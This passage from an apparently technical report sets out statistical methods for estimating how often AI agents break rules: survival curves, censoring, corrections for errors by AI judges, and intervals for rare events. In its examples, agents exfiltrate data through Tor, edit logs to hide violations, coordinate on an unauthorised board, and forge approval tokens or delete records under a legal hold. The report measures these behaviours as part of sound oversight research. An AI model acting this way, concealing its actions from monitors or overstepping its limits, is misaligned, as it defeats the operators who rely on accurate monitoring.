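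How many of the incident's 19 actions count as violations also depends on the definition. AISI had not told the agents to avoid the open internet or social engineering, because this had not seemed necessary for models with safety training. If a violation requires a written rule, some of the actions might not qualify. Bouke counts any action outside the scope that the operator has approved, regardless of the agent's intent. That definition would include them, but somebody would have to decide where an unwritten scope ends. Counting only actions that had an effect would exclude the most serious case, because a human maintainer rejected the malicious code.

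How an analyst groups repeated acts strongly affects the estimated risk of another violation after the first. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance at any step of deciding to copy a confidential folder, and copying takes five steps. If each step counts as a violation, about 80% of violations are followed immediately by another, compared with a 1% chance of a violation at other steps. The agent therefore seems 80 times as likely to break the rule right after a violation. If the five steps count as one violation, the chance of a new one starting at the next step is still 1%.

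Grouping violations can also hide escalation. An agent that makes one unapproved payment and then nine more may have made ten separate decisions, with a chance to stop at each. An analyst who merges the payments into one continuing violation would miss the increase they are looking for.

Whether a series of acts counts as one violation or several depends on whether the agent faced a new choice. Acts belong to the same violation if they carry out the same decision, against the same rule and the same target, with no return to compliance in between. An account that kept a false name through 81 turns of waiting is therefore one violation, while ten unapproved payments that each needed an approval are ten. Logs rarely record decisions directly, so analysts usually need a stand-in, such as treating acts within five steps of each other as one violation. They should choose the maximum gap before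 looking at the results, then repeat the analysis with shorter and longer gaps. If the violation rate appears to rise after a first violation, but the rise disappears with a slightly longer gap, the analysis probably split one violation into several.

Reporting the share of runs that contain a violation avoids the problem but discards information. In *Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026), AI judges label each simulated office task as safe or unsafe and count the actions that triggered the label, but each run counts only once in the headline rate. Unauthorised disclosures occurred in 16.5% of runs with no harmful influence on the agent, 60.1% with two such influences (for example, a pressuring supervisor and colleagues who cut corners), and 50.3% with three. Although the rate fell between two influences and three, the agents that did disclose something may have done so more often.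 The counts of triggering actions could help to check this.

### Correcting for a judge's errors

People cannot read every step of thousands of logs, so researchers often use another language model as a judge. Two numbers describe its accuracy. *Sensitivity* ($Se$) is the share of true violations that the judge flags, and *specificity* ($Sp$) is the share of clean steps that it leaves unflagged. If the true rate of violations is $p$, the rate of flags is

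$$r = Se \cdot p + (1-Sp)(1-p)$$

The second term accounts for false alarms, and it dominates when violations are rare. With a true rate of 0.1%, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.5%, the judge flags 90 of the 100 violations in 100,000 steps, but also about 500 of the 99,900 clean steps. The measured rate is therefore 0.59%, about six times the true rate, and only 15% of the flags are correct.

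A constant error of this kind inflates the whole curve without creating a trend, but a change in accuracy during a run can create a false one. If specificity falls from 99.5% to 99.0% in the later steps, perhaps because long logs are harder to judge, the rate of flags nearly doubles, from 0.59% to 1.09%, even though the agent's behavior hasn't changed. Falling sensitivity lowers the rate of flags and hides real increases, but when violations are this rare, sensitivity has to change much more than specificity to move the curve.

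Solving the formula for $p$ gives the *Rogan–Gladen* correction, which epidemiologists use for imperfect screening tests:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{r + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

With the correct values, the correction turns 0.59% back into 0.1%, but it is very sensitive to errors in the specificity. Assuming a specificity of 99.6% instead of 99.5% gives 0.21%, more than twice the true rate, and assuming 99.4% gives a negative number. Estimating a specificity of 99.5% to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 19,000 steps that people have confirmed as clean.

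Using one specificity for the whole run can make false escalation worse. If the true specificity falls to 99.0% late in the run but the analyst keeps using 99.5%, the corrected rate rises more than sixfold, from 0.10% to 0.66%, even though the uncorrected rate less than doubles. The correction removes only the false alarms expected at 99.5% specificity, so the additional ones make up most of the corrected rate. Analysts therefore need separate estimates of accuracy for early and late steps.

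Judge errors also corrupt the risk set, because an analyst removes a run at its first flag. With the accuracy in the example, the judge would flag 45% of all runs within 100 steps, although only 9.5% contain a violation. Missed violations have the opposite effect and keep runs in the risk set after they should have left. The agent discussed earlier has a 1% risk per step until its first violation and a 10% risk at every step afterwards. If the judge never raises a false alarm but misses half of all violations, the estimated hazard of a first violation starts at 0.5% and reaches 0.94% by step 50. The true hazard stays at 1%, but the estimate rises because the analyst counts some later violations as first ones.

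False alarms can also make violations seem more likely after an earlier violation, because they tend to cluster in particular logs. Suppose no agent breaks any rule, but one log in ten uses unusual tools that make the judge flag 4% of steps, while it flags 0.1% in all the others. The judge then flags 0.49% of steps on average, but 3.3% of steps that come right after a flag, because most flags come from the logs with unusual tools. The same pattern appears if a judge that sees its own earlier flags becomes more likely to flag later steps. Hiding its previous verdicts prevents this, but doesn't remove the effect of differences between logs.

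### Measured accuracy of AI judges

Published tests suggest that current judges fall well short of 99.5% specificity. For *HINTBench*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) built 596 agent runs averaging 24 steps, most of them written with the help of a language model. They marked the risky steps, such as booking a hotel when the user asked only for a comparison. Some of the marked steps are false statements rather than rule violations, so the test covers more than violation detection.

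The paper reports accuracy and F1, a score that combines the share of risky runs found with the share of flags that are right. Sensitivity and specificity follow from these by arithmetic:

| Judge | Sensitivity, whole runs | Specificity, whole runs | Sensitivity, cut runs | Specificity, cut runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people | 94% | 89% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88% | 76% | 40% | 94% |
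| GPT-5.5 | 86% | 60% | 45% | 87% |
| AgentDoG-Qwen-7B | 96% | 7% | 96% | 6% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 1% | 100% | 2% | 100% |

The last two are small models built to detect unsafe content or behaviour. One flagged nearly everything and the other almost nothing. However, Wang, Hou and colleagues used the models' standard prompts without adapting them to the task. The Rogan–Gladen correction cannot fix such results because its denominator, $Se + Sp - 1$, is close to zero for both models, which means their flags carry almost no information.

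These percentages apply to runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 24% of the safe runs. If the false alarms arose independently at each of about 24 steps, the specificity per step would be 98.8%. With a true violation rate of 0.1% per step, false alarms alone would then produce a measured rate above 1%, more than ten times the true rate.

Finding the risky steps is harder than judging the run as a whole. When asked to name the broad kind of risk, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 59% of the risky steps, and about 60% of the steps it marked matched a true one. Trained people scored close to 90% on both measures. An answer counts as correct if it falls within three steps of the true one, which is generous in runs of 24 steps with two or three risky steps each. For a hazard curve, an error of three steps matters little if the analyst groups steps into blocks of ten, but it can place an action on the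 wrong side of an event such as a blocked attempt.

Judging real logs is probably harder still. Three annotators reviewed 1,147 candidate runs, and the collection includes only those that all three accepted, which leaves out many borderline cases. Three quarters of the synthetic runs are risky, whereas violations in deployment may be rare. If 1% of runs contained a violation and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were as accurate as the table shows, only 3.5% of the runs it flagged would contain one.

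For the columns on cut runs, the researchers ended each risky run just after its first risky action, so the judge could not see what followed. Claude Sonnet 4.6's sensitivity fell by more than half. Part of the fall occurs because some whole runs contain further risky steps that the judge could catch. But the judge probably also relies on the aftermath, such as an error message or a complaint. A violation near the end of a run has little aftermath, so a judge that reads complete logs may miss a larger share of late violations than of early ones. If sensitivity per violation dropped from 88% early in a run to 40% at its end, a hazard that doubled over the run would produce slightly fewer correct flags at the end than at the start.

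Run length may also affect how accurately a model locates the step where an error began. In Wang and colleagues' study of task errors, the model placed the origin within one step of the human label in 66% of runs from a system with a median of about 9 steps, but in only 45% from a system with a median of about 33. Length is only one possible reason, because the two systems also fail in different ways and chance agreement is more likely in a short run. Having the judge reason more does not reliably help. In *HINTBench*, raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to high made it slightly better at locating risky steps but lowered its score for identifying risky runs.

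An analyst can measure such drift by having people label a random sample of steps from the early, middle and late parts of runs, and from before and after a first flag, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample has to include steps the judge did not flag, because reviewing only flagged steps reveals false alarms but not missed violations. The analyst then corrects the estimate for each part of the run separately.

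### Concealment

Agents sometimes make their own violations harder to detect. When someone challenged the malicious code in the AISI incident, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. Bouke treats concealment from an observe-only monitor as missing data that makes the estimated rates of both attempts and effects too low.

How concealment affects a measured trend depends on when it happens. Suppose the true hazard triples during a run, from 0.1% to 0.3%, while the agent learns to hide two thirds of its violations. A judge that catches 90% of the visible violations would detect a rate of 0.09% at both the start and the end, so the data would show no increase. An agent that starts hiding its actions only after its first violation would appear to have gone back to obeying the rules.

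The Rogan–Gladen correction doesn't help if the analyst measured sensitivity on violations already found, because that sample leaves out the best-hidden ones. Researchers can plant concealed violations in test logs to see how many the judge catches, but the result applies only to the concealment methods they thought of.

File histories, account records and network logs offer better protection if the agent cannot edit them, because they can reveal both missed violations and their dates. AISI discovered its incident through network monitoring, which on 28 July detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic. Staff then reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and by hand, and found that the behaviour had begun on 25 July. Dating the violations by the alert would have placed them up to three days late.

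## Runs that end early

Most runs end without a violation. The agent may finish its task, give up, run out of steps or crash. The estimated share of runs that break a rule depends on how the analyst treats these endings. The endings also determine which runs are still going at later steps, which can change the shape of the hazard curve even when no agent changes its behaviour.

| Ending | Treatment |
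|---|---|
| First violation | The event under study |
| Agent completes the task | Competing event |
| Agent gives up or hands over to a person | Competing event |
| Run reaches a step limit fixed in advance | Administrative censoring |
| Crash | Ordinary censoring if unrelated to risk, otherwise informative censoring |
| Operator or monitor stops the run | Informative censoring or competing event, depending on the question |

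*Right-censoring* means that observation ends before a violation has occurred, so the analyst knows only a lower bound on the time to a violation. In the simplest case, *administrative censoring*, researchers fix a step limit in advance. Because the limit doesn't depend on what the agent is doing, it doesn't single out risky or safe runs. Censoring is *informative* when it is related to the risk of a violation. For example, if a supervisor stops runs that look suspicious, the remaining runs are safer than the stopped ones. A *competing event* is an ending, such as completing the task, after which a violation can no longer occur in that run.

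How to treat a run that was stopped from outside depends on what is being estimated. Bouke counts a stop by a monitor as a competing event, which suits estimates of how often violations occur in the supervised system. For estimates of what the agent would have done without the monitor, the same stops are informative censoring.

Many published evaluations don't record enough to sort runs this way. In Bouke's audit, 79 of the 102 evaluations do not separate running out of budget from failing the task, and 58 do not record whether the agent stopped safely. Even a complete record of how runs ended can misrepresent the agent. Bouke cites an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that tried to abort its task during a security test. A misconfiguration made the command fail, and the agent tried to give up seven more times, but its log contains no successful stop.

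### Kaplan–Meier and Aalen–Johansen estimates

Take an invented log of 20 runs:

| Step | Runs at risk | First violations | Hazard | Runs that left afterwards without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 | 10% | 8 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 10% | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 20% | 4 |

Suppose that scheduled server maintenance cut off all the runs in the last column. The *Kaplan–Meier* estimator handles this case. With $d_j$ first violations among $n_j$ runs at risk at step $j$, it estimates the probability of no violation by step $t$ as

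$$\hat{S}(t) = \prod_{j=1}^{t}\left(1-\frac{d_j}{n_j}\right)$$

This is the product formula for a clean run, except that the risk set also shrinks when runs are censored. Here it gives 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648, so the estimated probability of a violation by step 3 is 35%. The share of runs with a recorded violation, 4 of 20 (20%), is too low an estimate because it counts a run cut off after one step as if it had stayed clean for three.

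Suppose instead that the runs in the last column finished their task. They can't break a rule afterwards, so 20% is the correct share. The Kaplan–Meier estimate would still be 35%, because the formula treats finished runs as if they had kept working with the same risk as the others. Dhodapkar and Pishori make the same assumption in their chain, where no run ever finishes.

The *Aalen–Johansen* estimator allows for both kinds of ending. Let $\hat{c}_j$ be the share of runs at risk that finish or give up at step $j$. The estimated probability of a violation by step $K$, called the *cumulative incidence*, is

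$$\hat{F}(K) = \sum_{t=1}^{K}\hat{h}_t\prod_{j=1}^{t-1}\left(1-\hat{h}_j-\hat{c}_j\right)$$

Each term is the probability that a run is still going at step $t$, multiplied by the hazard at that step. If half the departures at each step were completions and half were due to maintenance, at step 1 10% of runs would violate a rule and 20% would finish, leaving 70% to continue. Violations at step 2 would add 0.7 × 10% = 7%, and 49% of runs would continue. Violations at step 3 would add 0.49 × 20% = 9.8%, for a total of about 27%, which is between the other two answers.

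The hazards in the table are the same in all three cases, so treating completion as censoring doesn't distort the hazard at any step. The error arises when the analyst converts those hazards into a share of runs.

### The effect of completion and giving up on violation rates

Bouke gives a shorter formula for constant hazards. If a run has a violation hazard $h$ and a combined hazard $c$ for all competing events, the probability of a violation within a budget of $K$ steps is

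$$F(K) = \frac{h}{h+c}\left[1-(1-h-c)^K\right]$$

The bracket is the probability that the run has ended by step $K$, and the fraction is the share of endings that are violations. With $h$ at 1% and $c$ at 4%, the probability of a violation is 8.0% within 10 steps and 20% within 100. It never exceeds 20%, however many steps the run is allowed.

An analyst who ignores that some runs finish early would expect 63% of runs to include a violation by step 100, and might take the lower observed figure as evidence that the agent becomes safer over time. Solving $1-(1-h)^N$ for the hazard gives 0.83% per step from the 10-step figure and 0.22% from the 100-step figure, although the true hazard is 1% throughout. This apparent decline could hide a real increase in the hazard.

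Bouke also solves the formula for the largest budget that keeps the risk under a chosen limit. At these hazards, an operator who accepts a 10% chance of a violation can allow up to 13 steps. If the operator accepts 20% or more, no step limit is necessary. Both answers assume that the hazards stay constant and don't change with the budget.

The formula shows why agents can break rules more often on impossible tasks without becoming more likely to do so at any step. Here the violation hazard is always 1%:

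| Situation | Completion hazard | Giving-up hazard | Violation within 100 steps | Violation eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task is possible | 3% | 1% | 20% | 20% |
| Task is impossible | 0% | 1% | 43% | 50% |
| Task is impossible and agent never gives up | 0% | 0% | 63% | 100% |

In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested conditions close to those in the last two rows. They gave four models three tasks that no agent could complete within the rules. One was to shrink a record store to a target that could be reached only by deleting records under a legal hold. Having the software send an agent back to work when it stopped early, as in *Unfinished-Bench*, raised the share of runs with violations from 29.2% to 58.3%.

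If no run reached a step limit and the hazards were constant, the formula gives a $c$ of 2.4 times $h$ without persistence and 0.7 times $h$ with it. A 70% fall in the hazard of giving up would explain the whole increase, with no change in the violation hazard. The published scores are based only on the final state of each run, so they can't be used to test this explanation. Persistence may also have made agents more willing to break the rules. One commercial model had no violations in 48 runs without the added pressure and violations in 27% of runs with it, which is harder to attribute to longer runs alone.

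Bouke calculates a much larger contrast from OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident, in which agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board during a security evaluation. The evaluation had 898 tasks, of which no model had ever solved 198. These never-solved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board. The ratio of the two discussion rates is

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

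A task that no model had solved was thus about 47 times as likely to be discussed on the board as one that some model had solved. The total number of tasks discussed cancels out of this calculation, which assumes that both percentages refer to the same 898 tasks.

Bouke calls the result an incidence ratio rather than a hazard ratio because OpenAI's report doesn't give the number of attempts on each task. Runs on never-solved tasks could rarely end in success, so they may have lasted longer. For a rare event at a constant hazard, the probability that it occurs during a run is roughly proportional to the number of steps. If agents spent ten times as many steps on each never-solved task, exposure would account for a factor of 10 and leave a factor of 4.7. The true difference in exposure is unknown. The ratio is strong evidence that coordination concentrated on tasks the agents couldn't solve,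 but weak evidence about how the risk changed from step to step.

### Selection by different stopping rules

The hazard curve can mislead when a run's risk is related to when it ends. Suppose half of a large set of runs have a constant hazard of 0.1% per step (perhaps because their tasks involve no sensitive data) and the other half have a constant hazard of 1%. Under one stopping rule, the safer runs end at step 20 and the others continue to step 100. Under a second rule, every run ends at its first violation or at step 100, whichever comes first.

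| Step | Pooled hazard if safer runs finish at step 20 | Pooled hazard if only violations end runs before step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55% | 0.55% |
| 20 | 0.51% | 0.51% |
| 21 | 1.00% | 0.51% |
| 50 | 1.00% | 0.45% |
| 100 | 1.00% | 0.36% |

The first rule makes the hazard appear to double at step 21 because only the riskier runs are left. The second makes it appear to fall by a third because the riskier runs violate sooner and leave the risk set. No run's hazard changes in either case. This kind of sorting is also one possible reason for the falling hazard that Hamilton found in task failures.

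Separate curves for the two groups would be flat under both rules. If the log doesn't record which group each run belongs to, the analyst can limit the comparison to the steps that almost every run reaches, here the first 20. Under the second rule, letting runs continue after a violation would also keep the rate of all violations, counted over all runs, at 0.55% from step 1 to step 100.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran into this kind of problem in *MetaAct* when they compared two versions of an agent in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments. In some tasks, the agent has to select the thermometer before the object it is testing, and selecting the object first can end the run at once. Only one version of the agent had software that blocked such mistakes.

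Over 20 runs, the unblocked agent took 220 actions and the blocked agent took 625. Zhao and colleagues explain that the unblocked agent's runs often ended within one or two steps of a mistake, while the blocked agent's runs continued. They therefore prefer to measure the share of runs with a violation, which was 70% without blocking and 0% with it.

The concern about rates per action is justified. If each version had made one mistake in each of 14 of its 20 runs, the rate would be 6.4% per action in the short runs and 2.2% in the long ones, a threefold difference due entirely to run length. A rate per run has the opposite weakness, because a longer run has more chances to go wrong. The blocked agent had the longer runs here, so its result of 0% is convincing. In WebShop, a simulated online shop with a limit of 15 steps per run, the versions took similar numbers of actions, and both measures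 led to the same conclusion.

Zhao and colleagues also plot when the first violation occurs as a fraction of the run's length. This fraction is hard to interpret when violations end runs. A violation at step 3 that ends the run at step 4 looks late because it falls 75% of the way through, while the same violation in a 30-step run would fall 10% of the way through. Using the step number instead avoids this problem.

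### Crashes and stops related to risk

Kaplan–Meier and Aalen–Johansen estimates assume that censored runs would have had the same later risk as the runs that continued. A monitor that stops a run just before a violation breaks this assumption. Suppose the agent's hazard without a monitor is a constant 1%. The monitor stops 20% of imminent violations early in a run and 80% late in the run, when more of the log is available. The observed hazard then falls from 0.8% to 0.2%, although the agent behaves the same throughout. If the agent's hazard instead rose fourfold, from 0.25% to 1%, the observed hazard would stay at 0.2%.

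Some crashes depend on what the agent is doing. Wang and colleagues found an example in Who&When, a public collection of 184 failed runs by teams of agents answering questions. Of these runs, 58 came from Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs others that browse the web, read files and write code. In 26 of the 58, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the directing agent and ended the run. In 25 of those 26, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

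An analyst who treated every final answer as a completion would therefore misclassify 25 crashes. Who&When contains only runs that failed to answer a question correctly, so it doesn't show how often the system crashes in general, and these failures aren't rule violations. But the Who&When runs do show that an ending can look like an agent's decision when it isn't. The director's request had triggered the crash in these 25 runs, but the people who labelled the collection blamed a different agent for 21 of the failures. Wang and colleagues recommend that evaluations report such runs separately.

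These crashes could bias a violation hazard, depending on what triggers the filter. If material about hacking or weapons triggers it, and agents are also more likely to break a rule in runs with such material, the crashes remove the riskier runs and lower the pooled hazard. If the filter blocks requests at random, the crashes are ordinary censoring and don't bias the hazard.

Dropping crashed runs from the analysis means assuming that they resembled the other runs. In their experiment on impossible tasks, Lee and colleagues excluded 254 invalid runs, most of them because the model returned no content even after retries. This is better than counting them as safe, which would let technical failures lower the violation rate. But if a model sometimes returns nothing when it would otherwise refuse, excluding those runs makes violations look more common than they were.

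An analyst who doesn't know why runs were cut off can still calculate lower and upper limits on the share with a violation. If all the departures in the log of 20 runs were unexplained crashes, 12 runs were cut off before step 3 for unknown reasons. The share with a violation by step 3 is 20% (4 of 20) if none of those 12 would have had one by then, and 80% (16 of 20) if all of them would have. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of 35% lies within this range, but only the assumption about the missing runs justifies choosing it. Fewer unexplained endings would narrow the range.

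### Censoring in two survival studies of language models

Two studies from 2025 and 2026 apply survival analysis to language models, though neither measures rule violations in ordinary agent work. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, which has the simpler design, covers 84,540 runs in which an agent could claim a small reward at any step or wait 20 steps for a larger one. The study treated runs that reached step 20 without a claim as right-censored. The agent had no task to finish early and could give up only by claiming, so there was no competing event and the Kaplan–Meier estimator is appropriate.

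About 6% of agents claimed at the first step, after which the hazard averaged less than 1% per step. Sorting could explain part of this drop, because the pooled curve combines eight models and several assigned personalities, and the agents most inclined to claim leave first. But sorting among models cannot explain all of it, because the hazard also peaked early within some individual models. Others had a nearly flat hazard or a second rise near the end.

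Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, studied how long nine models keep to a correct answer when a user keeps challenging it. They defined the event as the first answer inconsistent with the original and right-censored conversations that stayed consistent for eight rounds, a limit that was also fixed in advance. They kept only conversations that began with a correct answer, so the models were not all tested on the same questions. A stronger model's conversations probably included harder questions, on which it may have been easier to sway.

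The most surprising result is that a large change in the meaning of the user's messages ("drift") raised the hazard sharply when it occurred from one message to the next, but seemed to lower it when it was the total over the conversation so far. Li and colleagues suggest that models adapt as a conversation shifts.

Selection is another possible explanation. Suppose half of all conversations are fragile and half are sturdy, and each large shift causes an inconsistent answer in 50% of the surviving fragile conversations and 5% of the surviving sturdy ones. The average risk is then 27.5% at the first shift, 20.5% at the second and 14.8% at the third. It falls as drift accumulates because the fragile conversations tend to fail first, even though no model adapts.

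Li and colleagues reject the idea that the result is a statistical artefact, because two kinds of model produce it. One estimates how drift multiplies the hazard, and the other estimates how drift lengthens or shortens the time to failure. Their agreement is weak evidence against selection, since both models use the same surviving conversations. The second model also summarises drift over each conversation. If the summary covers only the rounds before a failure, longer conversations will have more total drift simply because they have more rounds.

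Another result in the paper seems to conflict with the protective effect. Conversations in the top quarter of total drift had a median survival of 4.2 rounds, compared with at least 7.8 for the low-risk group. The effect is therefore uncertain, and a randomised comparison of conversations with different amounts of earlier drift would test it better.

Neither study needed the Aalen–Johansen estimator, because each allowed only one kind of event before a fixed limit. Most agent tasks also end when the agent finishes or gives up, so applying the studies' methods unchanged to ordinary agent logs would overstate the share of runs that break a rule.

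### What happens after a first violation

If every run ends at its first violation, the logs contain no evidence about whether the agent would have broken more rules afterwards. An agent whose risk of breaking a rule jumps from 1% to 10% after its first violation would leave the same logs as one whose risk stays at 1%, and no statistical correction could distinguish the two agents. This problem affects environments such as ScienceWorld, where a mistake can end the run, and deployments where an operator shuts the agent down as soon as it breaks a rule.

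The missing steps can also include the agent correcting itself. Bouke describes an Anthropic research model that broke into a computer during a security test, realised that the computer was unrelated to its assignment, and stopped its attack. A log that ended at the break-in would omit the decision to stop. Bouke's own model also ends at the first effect outside the agent's limits, so his proposed reporting standard includes a separate field for what happens afterwards.

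Letting runs continue creates another selection problem when a violation helps the agent finish. In one of Lee and colleagues' tasks, the agent has to deploy new software but lacks the required approval token. An agent that forges the token can deploy and finish soon afterwards. Many runs would then have few steps after the violation, and the runs with the most would come from agents that still couldn't complete the task. A high rate of further violations in those longer runs might reflect the difficulty of the task rather than an effect of the first violation.

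### Agents that know their budget

A step limit fixed in advance doesn't bias the estimated hazard up to that limit. But an agent that knows the limit may change its behaviour. With two steps left, it might skip an approval that it would wait for with fifty left. Bouke points out that the hazard can then depend on the number of steps remaining. The estimates are still valid for runs with the same limit, but they may not apply to runs with a different one.

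For example, suppose an agent has a hazard of 0.2% per step until the last ten steps of its budget, when the hazard rises to 2%. With a budget of 50 steps, the hazard rises at step 41, and 25% of runs have a violation by the end. With a budget of 100 steps, it rises at step 91, and 32% of runs have a violation. An analyst who saw only the 50-step runs and assumed the hazard would stay at 2% after step 50 would predict violations in 73% of the 100-step runs.

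The increase in this example is real escalation, because the agent's risk rises within each run. The rise is caused by the approaching limit, not the number of steps already taken. Plotting the hazard against steps remaining, instead of step number, would place the jump at the same point for both budgets. Pooling the two sets of runs by step number would also blur the jumps, since only some runs at step 45 would be near their limit.

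Agents in the delayed-reward study knew they had to wait 20 steps, and they got the larger reward only if they reached the end. Their hazard curve may therefore have a different shape under a 50-step limit.

Bouke argues that knowing its budget can change an agent's hazard, but he doesn't measure the effect. Of the evaluations he audited, 90 do not state whether the agent knew its budget. He proposes running the same tasks at several budgets, once with the limit hidden and once with it disclosed at each budget. He would then test whether the hazards estimated at some budgets predict the violation rates at others.

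## Estimating rates from very few violations

An agent that usually follows its rules may commit one violation in thousands of steps, or none in the whole log. The estimated hazard is then zero or depends on one or two violations. One more violation late in the runs can create an apparent trend.

### No violations: the rule of three

Suppose a log contains $n$ independent steps without a violation. If the hazard is a constant $h$, the probability of such a log is $(1-h)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the hazard at which a clean log of this length would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

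$$(1-h)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-h) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad h \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step uses the approximation $\ln(1-h) \approx -h$, which holds when $h$ is small. Statisticians call the result the *rule of three*. After 1,000 clean steps, the upper limit is 0.3%. At that hazard, 26% of 100-step runs would contain a violation. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean steps, and lowering it to one in a million takes 3 million. If a judge catches only half of all violations, each limit doubles.

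Late steps usually have looser limits because fewer runs reach them. If 100 runs go through steps 1 to 10 and ten runs go through steps 91 to 100, all without a violation, the upper limit is 0.3% for the early steps and 3% for the late ones. The estimated curve is flat at zero, but the data can't rule out a large increase.

The rule also applies to whole runs. In the AISI incident, five models took no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs combined. If all five had the same rate, the upper limit on that rate would be 6.6% of runs, above the 2.9% observed for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each had about nine runs, the limit for any one of them would be 28%, above even the 20.9% observed for Claude Mythos 5.

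### Exact and Bayesian intervals

When a log contains a few violations, an analyst needs a lower limit as well. The upper limit of the *Clopper–Pearson* interval, also called the exact binomial interval, is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing the observed number of violations or fewer. The lower limit is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing that number or more.

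A Bayesian interval combines the data with a *prior*, a distribution that describes which rates were plausible beforehand. The usual choice is a beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$. After $x$ violations in $n$ steps, the updated distribution is a beta distribution with parameters $a+x$ and $b+n-x$, so the prior works like violations and clean steps added to the log. The table gives 95% intervals for 1,000 steps:

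| Method | 0 violations | 1 violation | 3 violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.00–0.37% | 0.00–0.56% | 0.06–0.87% |
| Bayesian, flat prior ($a=b=1$) | 0.00–0.37% | 0.02–0.56% | 0.11–0.87% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior ($a=b=\tfrac{1}{2}$) | 0.00–0.25% | 0.01–0.47% | 0.08–0.80% |
| Bayesian, informed prior ($a=1$, $b=9{,}999$) | 0.00–0.03% | 0.00–0.05% | 0.01–0.08% |

The Clopper–Pearson limit for zero violations is 0.37% instead of 0.3% because a two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% in each tail. The flat prior treats all rates as equally plausible, while the Jeffreys prior, a standard alternative, gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1. The informed prior averages one violation in 10,000 steps, a rate that might come from tests of an earlier model. With three violations in 1,000 steps, the observed rate is 0.3%, but the interval under the informed prior ends at 0.08%. If the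 new model is worse than the old one, this prior makes the estimate too low to show it. More data reduces the difference between the priors. With 300 violations in 100,000 steps, the flat and informed priors give posterior means of 0.30% and 0.27%.

A prior can also create a false trend. The clean log described earlier has 1,000 early steps and 100 late ones. Under the flat prior, the average estimate is 1/1,002 (0.1%) for the early steps and 1/102 (1.0%) for the late steps. The estimated hazard rises tenfold even though the agent never broke a rule, because the late steps contain too little data to outweigh the prior. A strong informed prior instead understates a real late increase by pulling the estimate back towards the old rate.

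Many evaluations instead use the normal approximation, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. For zero violations it gives an interval of zero width, and for one violation in 1,000 steps it gives −0.10% to 0.30%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that such intervals fail on small datasets and recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an approximation that works better for small counts. Its simulation draws the true rate evenly from between 0 and 1. The flat prior makes the same assumption, so the Bayesian interval had to perform well on average. Very few of the simulated rates would be as low as 0.1%. For a claim that an agent is safe, Clopper–Pearson is more cautious because it covers the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is.

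### Steps needed to detect a rise

To test for escalation, an analyst might compare the hazards in the first and second halves of runs, $h_1$ and $h_2$. The standard formula for the number of independent steps needed in each half is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[h_1(1-h_1)+h_2(1-h_2)]}{(h_2-h_1)^2}$$

The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

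| First half | Second half | Steps needed in each half | Expected violations in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 78,400 | 196 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 | 71 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 7,800 | 31 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 | 69 |

Detecting a doubling of the hazard takes about 70 violations, whether the hazard starts at 0.1% or 1%. At 0.1%, this requires somewhat more than 470 runs of 100 steps, because runs leave the risk set after their first violation.

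In a smaller study with 5,000 steps in each half, an analyst expects five violations in the first half and ten in the second, and the test detects this doubling only about a quarter of the time. When it does, the result exaggerates the increase, because the observed difference must be at least 0.15 percentage points to count as significant and the true difference is 0.10.

Having few violations also limits how detailed a hazard curve can be. A common rule of thumb for regression is one parameter for every ten events. By that rule, 70 violations support about seven parameters, and a separate baseline for each of 100 steps would need about 1,000 violations. With so few violations, it is more realistic to group steps into a few blocks or fit a straight line.

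### What one repeat violation can show

Testing whether one violation makes another more likely requires even more data. At a hazard of 0.1% per step, 23,500 steps yield about 23 violations. If runs continue after a violation, about 23 steps directly follow one. If violations are independent, the expected number of repeats in those steps is 23 × 0.1%, or about 0.02.

Seeing no repeats in the 23 steps is only weak evidence that the risk stays low after a violation. The 95% upper limit on the risk at the next step is 12%, more than a hundred times the ordinary risk. Even if the risk rose tenfold after a violation, to 1%, there would be a 79% chance of seeing no repeats in 23 steps.

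A single repeat has only a 2.3% chance if violations are independent, so it is some evidence against independence. The estimated risk of another violation at the next step is 1 in 23, or 4.3%, but the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0.11% to 22%, so the true increase could be anything from negligible to two-hundredfold. To detect a tenfold increase with 80% power in a one-sided test, an analyst needs about 300 violations, which at this hazard means about 300,000 steps.

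The 2.3% applies only if the analyst decided in advance to look at the next step. Someone who searches the ten steps after each violation has 230 chances to find a repeat and a 21% probability of finding at least one by luck. Even a real excess of repeats doesn't show that the first violation caused the second. The two could be parts of one act or false alarms that cluster in one log, or the run could have been riskier from the start.

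### Averages within runs

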